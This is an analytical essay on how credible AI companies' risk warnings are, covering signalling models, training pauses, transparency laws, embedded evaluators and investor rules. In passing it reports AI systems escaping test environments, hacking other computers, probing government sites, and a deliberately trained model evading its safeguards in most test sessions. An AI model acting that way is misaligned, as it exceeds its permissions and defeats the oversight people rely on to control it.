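Solving for x gives x = ½ − 2b. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the two messages lead to responses of 0.15 and 0.65. A company facing a risk of 0.25 wants a response of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "below 0.3". A company facing a risk of 0.35 wants a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above 0.3".

This company can have at most two credible messages, because a third would require b to be less than 1/12, or about 0.083. If b is 0.25 or more, the cut falls to zero or below and no message is credible, so the public responds with 0.5 whatever the company says.

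These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured b for a real AI company. But the example shows that an alarmist company's warnings are vaguer than its reassurances. Its warning means only "above 0.3", which covers more than two-thirds of the scale, while its reassurance means "below 0.3", a narrower range. Listeners who think Anthropic exaggerates therefore have particular reason to take notice when it says something is safe, as when it wrote that its attack on lattice cryptography posed no practical threat.

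The pattern reverses for a company that wants less alarm. If it wants a response 0.1 lower than the risk, the cut moves to ½ + 2b, or 0.7, and listeners respond at 0.35 to reassurance and 0.85 to a warning. The warning is now the more precise message, because it covers only risks from 0.7 to 1, while reassurance covers everything below 0.7. Listeners would therefore learn more from a warning by Huang, who dismisses such warnings, than from another one by Amodei.

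In the model, the public knows which way the company leans, but people disagree about which way Anthropic leans. Sacks thinks it exaggerates the danger to get regulation. Some critics in the safety movement think it plays down the danger of its own work. Someone who doesn't know who is right can't tell whether to assume the danger is greater or smaller than Anthropic says.

Even so, a moderately biased speaker is worth hearing. In the example with b = 0.1, using the two honest messages instead of staying silent cuts the public's average squared error by 63 percent, from 0.083 to 0.031. The company also does better on average when the public's error is smaller, which gives it a reason to give something up to become more credible.

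### Costly signals and outside verification

One way to buy credibility is a costly signal, an act that a speaker would find too expensive if the accompanying words were insincere. A cost is not enough by itself. It separates sincere speakers from insincere ones only if

cost to a sincere speaker < gain from being believed < cost to an insincere speaker

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any company, and a six-week delay costs it 12 in sales. An insincere company won't delay, because it would lose more than it gains. A sincere company loses the same sales but values the reduction in danger it expects from the delay at 6. Its net loss is therefore 6, which is less than the 10 it gains from being believed, so it delays, and the public can tell the two apart. The public would learn nothing if the delay cost only 8 in sales, because both companies would delay, or if it cost 20, because neither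 would.

Deliberately wasting money can sometimes make a warning believable too. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studied speakers who can destroy money as well as talk. Earlier researchers had found that this option can let speakers convey more than words alone. It works when speakers with more alarming news have more to gain from being believed, and so will destroy more money to prove it. A delay seems a better signal than wasted money, though, because the time may also be useful for safety work.

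The other remedy is to let someone check the statement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Economists showed in 1981 that silence is then revealing. Suppose companies want to look safe and can prove how risky their models are. The safest company publishes its proof. The public then assumes the silent companies are worse than average, so the safest of the silent companies publishes too, and this continues until only the most dangerous company has a reason to stay quiet.

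AI companies have an innocent reason to withhold some evidence, because publishing it would help competitors or attackers. Anthropic gave this reason for its cuts to METR's October assessment, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the missing evidence was alarming or merely sensitive. Companies can partly solve this problem by letting an outside assessor see all the evidence and say publicly whether the cuts changed the conclusion.

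Many real statements are more credible than cheap talk but fall short of proof, because lying is risky even when nobody can check the statement right away. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of catastrophic risks, and a company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors. But companies also list remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from such lawsuits, so the warning is better evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to disclose it than that it thinks the danger is likely.

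### When a sacrifice raises the share price

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a training delay that should have worried shareholders. They were up about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45, which added $190 billion to the company's value, according to 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

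If the announcement caused the rise, the delay looks much less like a sacrifice. In the example above, suppose any company that delays gains an extra 5 from investors. The insincere company's cost falls from 12 to 7, which is less than the 10 it gains from being believed, so it delays too. A company's share price already reflects the sales investors expect it to lose, so a rise means they expected no net cost.

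But Anthropic's cryptography papers also came out that day, and shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8 to 12 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.4 percent without delaying anything. 정 also suggests that bargain hunters were buying, because Anthropic's shares had fallen below their original price of $83 the week before. The shares had already gained about 11 percent on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). About half of the day's rise came after the market opened, when traders had had a chance to read the essay.

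If the company's directors thought the shares would fall and delayed anyway, the delay was good evidence that they meant what they said, but outsiders don't know what they expected. The next delay will be weaker evidence, because every AI company has now seen that investors may not punish one.

### Promises and actions in 2026

Several public commitments can be compared with what the companies did.

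| Date in 2026 | Company | Words | Action | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Removed its unilateral commitment to pause | No fixed trigger for stopping remained |
| August | OpenAI | Promised new controls after the Hugging Face attack | Disclosed a pause in some training | Two weeks, with the largest planned reinforcement learning runs still on hold |
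| September | OpenAI | Agreed that companies need to pace the frontier | Paused training of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next | Adopted its own wait | 14 days |
| November | Anthropic | Called for slowing down enough to develop AI safely | Delayed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

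The February change is the largest item on the list and the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings. Anthropic had said in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, that it would pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* gave the argument for dropping this commitment, which is that a company that stopped alone would fall behind others while doing little to reduce overall risk. The newsletter also described this reasoning as dangerous because looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

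Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She had never thought highly of the policy because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) found a similar retreat across the industry and noted that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now accepted it.

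Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in November it delayed a training run. But when a company promises in advance to pause, outsiders know what will trigger the pause and can complain if the company carries on. Without such a promise, they can only wait to see what the company decides. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. This is a fair point about rules written in 2023, before anyone knew what dangerous models would look like, but it would also justify replacing the old trigger with a better one.

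In the November essay, Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, between about a sixth and a quarter of the length Amodei recommends for law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to investors and competitors. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Anthropic probably gives up little by waiting, because a company that needs two weeks to test a new model properly would have to wait that long anyway.

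The training delay is more substantial. Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. It has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Nolan, the staff it is moving to safety and security work come from the teams that build its models, and dozens more had already moved in recent months. A company in a close race would miss them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. This makes the delay a stronger signal, since a company that has just had an accident may have no choice. Still, outsiders had never seen the original schedule, so they have to take Anthropic's word that the delay was six weeks.

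OpenAI has paused training after incidents. In August it said it had stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). In September it stopped training its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

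Accounts of that pause differ on when it began and what prompted it. Condon wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on Friday 25 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and gives a different immediate cause, a research model that had gained limited internet access. If those dates are right, the pause was almost half over when the public heard about it.

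On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a model that customers would pay for is expensive, but an insincere company might have made the same decision. The announcement came the evening before AI executives were due to meet Trump, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described growing pressure on the companies to take responsibility for misuse.

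The training pauses may also have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than they seem. In early September, the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers instead. The pauses could still have made OpenAI's models safer, but they are weak evidence of whether the company would pause training when doing so was really inconvenient.

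### The ignored warnings at OpenAI

A company's private conduct is better evidence, though outsiders rarely see it. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) that two employees had emailed OpenAI's top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

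In June, the month before the attack, OpenAI publicly described itself as "clear-eyed about the risks". The emails suggest that at least some of its executives were focused mainly on the release date. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced similar complaints back to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its frontier releases. After resigning, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company rushed from launch to launch without enough caution. 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) summarised his article.

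In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its development, but recognised that it needed to improve faster. The article also reports that, according to employees, Brockman and the head of information security made most day-to-day security decisions and Altman was not deeply involved. If the employees are right, Altman's warnings could have been completely sincere and still had little effect on how OpenAI tested its models. Listeners can therefore better predict a company's behaviour if they consider who makes its decisions as well as who speaks for it in public.

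### Two lists about Anthropic

In October Amodei and Nathan Calvin, the Encode advocate who had attacked Anthropic's draft bill, argued about whether the company's conduct matches its words. Calvin listed nine things that seemed inconsistent with its reputation, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the fact that Claude now led 26 percent of AI development tasks. He also cited the February change and a letter to Congress, later partly retracted, that attributed Claude's unauthorised hacking to a badly configured test rather than misaligned goals.

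*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei wrote that over the past year Anthropic had made many choices that were good for safety and expensive for the company, and that these far outweighed Calvin's examples. He listed delaying the general release of Claude Mythos, blocking a wide range of biological questions, refusing to sell to companies based in China, clashing with the US Department of War, and giving 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He conceded that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, and called the computing deals ordinary business.

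Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had been costly but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. The choices also differ in what they show about Anthropic. Refusing Chinese customers shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, or for good relations with American security officials, but not that it believes AI might escape human control. Holding back Claude Mythos is better evidence about a warning, because Anthropic gave up sales of the model it said was dangerous. Nothing on Amodei's list shows that Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier, which is what Calvin's list is mostly about.

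### "If it is so dangerous, why build it?"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the same nonprofit's sentence about extinction in 2023. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules in its own interest, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

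*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, but also people who agree on almost nothing else about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who also signed, is known for wanting AI to develop as fast as possible. Both can see a conflict between Anthropic's warnings and its work, but Soares would resolve it by ending the work, and Verdon presumably by ending the warnings. Accusing Anthropic of inconsistency therefore doesn't establish whether the warnings or the work is mistaken.

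The organisers singled out Anthropic because, they wrote, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Public claims like this are supposed to invite scrutiny. But if critics are hardest on the company that admits the most danger, its rivals may conclude that it is safer to admit less. The charge about pledges is well supported, although the word "quietly" is questionable because Anthropic published the change on its own website.

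Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who has written about AI risk for years, responded to Amodei's September essay by comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h when the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 50 km/h had been too generous and changed it to 85 km/h.

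He estimates the total delay by assuming that AI passes out of human control after six more generations of Claude and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. The waits then add up to 84 days, less than three months. Both assumptions favour Anthropic, since six generations may be too many and researchers would keep working with older models during the waits.

The same calculation is much more favorable to the law Amodei proposes. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to roughly 12 to 18 months, which is within the "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger. By Häggström's method, then, the delay Amodei proposes for everyone is about the right length for his stated purpose, but what Anthropic does alone falls far short.

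Häggström thinks this gap is morally indefensible. He argues that someone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever anyone else does. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position the writer Scott Alexander opposed in a widely discussed essay in November. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote replies in favour of SURA.

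### Amodei's reply

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI means "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Because many companies and countries can build powerful AI, he argues, a careful company at the frontier can reduce the total risk through its own models and its influence on others. He believes that less careful developers and authoritarian states would carry on if Anthropic stopped. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

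A company can consistently favour a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone, which answers the simplest version of the charge. A shopkeeper can support a law that closes all shops on Sundays and still open on Sundays until it passes, because closing alone would send customers next door. But this defence works only for someone who is really trying to get the law passed, which is why Anthropic's weak draft bill in October did so much damage to its credibility.

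The excuse that someone else would have done it doesn't answer Häggström, who would say that risking everyone's life is very different from selling groceries on a Sunday. Most people don't accept that excuse for serious harm. Amodei needs the stronger claim that Anthropic's participation makes the harm less likely, and he makes it, writing that the company's strategy could reduce overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

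### Would others build it anyway?

That claim depends on what would happen without Anthropic, and it combines several predictions that deserve different amounts of confidence.

Other developers would almost certainly try to build more powerful AI. OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have the money and staff to do it, and Chinese developers are close behind. The US government does not intend to stop them. Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

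It is much less clear whether they would build it as soon. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the others. Companies race partly because of each other, so each can truthfully say that its rivals would carry on without it, even if all of them would rather slow down. There are also signs that OpenAI doesn't always race at full speed. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI also paused training twice without waiting for others to join. Those pauses were short and followed accidents, so they don't show that it would have stopped for long if Anthropic had.

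It is also uncertain how much more dangerous other companies' AI would be. The ignored emails at OpenAI support Amodei's view that some of his competitors are less careful. But 杨 notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their most capable systems got out of test environments and attacked other computers. Anthropic may well be the most careful of them, but the known incidents don't show that the difference is large.

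A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the size of the difference matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent without Anthropic, and that with Anthropic in the race, a third of the danger comes from its models instead of a rival's. If Anthropic's care halves that part, the total falls to about 16.7 percent. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises that total by a quarter, it comes to 20.8 percent, and the world would have been slightly safer without the company. An increase of a fifth would exactly cancel the benefit of Anthropic's care. Nobody, including Amodei, knows whether the real effect of Anthropic's participation is to raise or lower the risk.

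Even if others would build the technology anyway, that is a reason for a company to stay near the front, not necessarily to lead. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei writes in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If he is right, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its good influence. Mowshowitz makes the same point and adds that the safety standard Anthropic encourages others to copy is "woefully inadequate".

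The belief that others would build a technology anyway can also persist after the evidence for it is gone. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would get there first. By the end of 1944, intelligence suggested that Germany had no serious programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the only scientist known to have quit the project for that reason. The others had new reasons to continue by then, including the war with Japan and curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

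Amodei's promise to stop has a similar weakness. It depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they would have to change their minds while running a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The promise would be much easier to believe if they published in advance which test results or incidents would make them stop, and who besides themselves would decide when to do so.

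## How do public statements relate to transparency rules and norms?

Amodei's September essay linked to Anthropic's August risk report, a much longer and drier document that probably few of his readers opened. AI companies produce several kinds of risk documents, and California and the EU now require some of them. These documents differ from a leader's essay in who decides their contents, how regularly they appear, whether outsiders can check them, and what happens if they are false.

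### An essay beside the formal documents

| | Who chooses the content | Is it regular? | Can outsiders check it? | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's essay | The leader | No | Rarely, except for claims about released models | Embarrassment, occasionally a lawsuit |
| System card | The company, above a legal minimum | Yes, with each major model | Partly, by testing the model | Possible fine in California |
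| Risk report | The company | Fairly; Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August | Only reviewers who see the full version | Possible fine in California |
| Incident report to a government | The company, on points set by law | No, it follows an incident | Officials can, but the public seldom sees it | Possible fine |
| Audit | The auditor, within an agreed scope | Depends on the contract or law | The auditor sees the evidence and the public sees the conclusions | Mostly damage to the auditor's reputation |

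The essay is the weakest source on most of these points, but the company also controls much of what goes into the formal documents. Amodei acknowledged in September that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed the sentence as an admission that a long document can still be incomplete.

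In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement may well have been true, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own staff had.

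Information can also reach researchers without reaching customers. On 1 September, Anthropic published a study of a model it had deliberately trained to cheat. The model tried to get around the safeguards on its actions in 38 percent of test sessions with one prompt and 86 percent with a more forceful one. Ball then read the security page for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that it discussed manipulation only as something an outside attacker might attempt. She accepts that the model was a broken research specimen. The comparison version made such attempts in 0 and 2 percent of sessions, so her example doesn't show that customers were in danger.

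A leader can publish an essay on the day something changes, whereas Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* considered this a long gap at the current pace of AI. But the report included a model that Anthropic had not released, and essays and system cards rarely cover such models. On a test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers, this model scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Numbers like these make it much easier to assess Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up AI research.

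### What the rules require in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and review it every year;
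- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of AI, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

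*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify it. The law doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet, but the evidence is supposed to help legislators write better rules later.

Under the incident rule, an event generally counts as critical only if it kills or injures somebody, or if a model deceives its own developer to evade control in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers but hurts nobody, the event might not qualify. Ziosi argues that California needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.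 The public will therefore still learn of most incidents from the company, the victim or a journalist.

Employees could fill some of the gap, but California's AI law protects fewer of them than its supporters claimed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The strongest protections now go to staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on a product team who notices that a leader's public claim is false may not qualify for them.

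New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

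The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They must usually bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Most of this information goes to officials, and the public gets summaries at most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act binds all of them regardless, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million,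 whichever is higher.

### Do these rules cover what executives say?

None of these rules requires a chief executive to speak to the public. The EU can fine a company for giving the Commission misleading information, but an essay on a personal website does not count as information given to the Commission.

California's law forbids a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban covers more than the documents the law requires, so it could plausibly apply to a chief executive who speaks for the company on a podcast. If the executive falsely told listeners that staff monitored every model during testing, the state's attorney general could ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million.

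The law has two large exceptions. It does not punish good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which protects most honest forecasts. It also defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Amodei's forecast about a hijacked internet describes harm on that scale, though for the whole industry. His forecast about entry-level jobs falls outside the law.

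A written commitment is much easier to enforce than a forecast, but companies can still dispute its wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. A leader who expects such disputes has a reason to keep the company's commitments vague, and the law lets each company write its own framework.

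### Do the companies that warn most disclose most?

Two indices allow a rough comparison. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades conduct as well as openness, and its experts use public evidence and companies' survey answers. Seven companies appeared in the December 2025 editions of both.

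| Company | Transparency score, out of 100 | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

Anthropic came first in this group on both measures, which fits its leader's frequent talk of risk. But it disclosed fewer than half of the items in the transparency index, and the gap between OpenAI, whose leaders have warned of extinction, and Meta, whose leader dismisses such talk, was only four points. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, yet xAI tied for last among the 13 companies in the index. IBM scored highest of all 13, with 95, though its leaders are not known for warning of catastrophe. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what went into a model before they buy it, and their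 demands seem to have led to more disclosure than fear of superintelligence has.

The safety grades match the leaders' warnings better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places, and their leaders all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. This is partly because the experts consider leaders' statements when they grade. But no company got better than a D for existential safety, the subject several of these leaders have spoken about most. That grade covers a company's plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

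Seven companies are too few to establish a pattern. The transparency index also gives no extra weight to the facts most relevant to catastrophic risk, so a company could score well by describing its data suppliers while saying nothing about its internal models. Still, the results suggest that having an outspoken leader is not a reliable sign that a company is transparent.

### Evaluators inside the company

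Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access to a company, because companies choose what to omit. According to Basu, he told reporters that the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluators, was only "a start".

Even before Amodei's September commitment, some outsiders could see more than the public. In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. But terms varied between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of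 their conclusions, but the only evidence they had was the company's internal report.

The new terms are better for the evaluators. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, with access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

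Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment show how much the power to remove material matters. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but defended them as a way to avoid helping rivals. He may be right, since the details concerned how to speed up AI research. But the cuts leave the public with the least information about the subject of Amodei's most alarming warnings.

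Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because it helps businesses adopt AI and so benefits when they trust the models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also from Anthropic, announced that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But that is about $200 million a year for Accenture, which has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could probably afford to lose the work. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

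Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR plainly is not, because it is too small and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would have to step aside under the rules that apply to accountants. METR previously wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

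Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. They work for the public and have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and the bank can't remove them. Even that may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. Its supervisors had noticed many of its weaknesses but had not made its managers fix them in time.

An evaluator without formal power can still have some influence. In May, METR found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also published an updated review, which anticipated changes to the public version of the report. Ignoring such a finding would embarrass a company that has publicly said how much it values outside scrutiny.

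Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could verify the way an accountant checks a company's books against settled rules. Researchers also have no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. An evaluator who declares the risk low is therefore offering an expert opinion. Cotra concludes that companies should publish the evidence itself so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly said, according to EconoTimes, that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

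Cotra's objection applies much more to judgements than to facts. No standard exists for deciding whether a model is safe enough, but an evaluator with a desk and a laptop could find out whether a company monitored its models during tests or waited the 14 days it promised. Leaders' credibility depends most on factual claims like these, and publishing the answers would help rivals very little.

California has started to write some of the missing standards. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Governor Newsom signed laws in September 2026 that his office described as the country's first standards for independent AI audits. In December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Under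 such a law, a company could no longer end the arrangement at will.

### Speaking to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must follow much older rules about what its leaders may say. Before its first share offering in the United States, during what lawyers call the quiet period, the company has to avoid publicity outside the official prospectus that might stir up demand for the shares. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering, and Google then added the whole interview to its prospectus. Salesforce postponed its offering that year after its chief executive let a *New York Times* reporter follow him around.

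Amodei published long essays during Anthropic's quiet period. The company had announced its preliminary filing by early June, and his essays appeared in June and September. He published another on 30 November, eleven days after trading began, when many companies are still careful about what they say. Regulators might not see an essay that asks for slower progress as an attempt to sell shares, since it would be an odd way to do so. But if Burry is right that such warnings talk up the share price, they are the kind of publicity the rule is meant to prevent.

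The prospectus must describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." This warning resembles Amodei's essays but has different legal consequences. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A general warning may not protect the company. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned that security problems might occur when it allegedly knew that one already had. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI company that warns investors that its models might attack other people's computers could face a similar lawsuit if they already have.

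Essays, interviews and posts can lead to lawsuits too, but investors usually have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2018 Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the US securities regulator, but a jury cleared him in 2023 in a lawsuit brought by investors. Forecasts get more protection. A listed company is generally safe if it labels a forecast as a forecast and explains what could make it wrong. This protection does not cover first share offerings, so Amodei's legal position was probably somewhat safer in November than in September.

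### Promises to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any business that deceives consumers, even unintentionally. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

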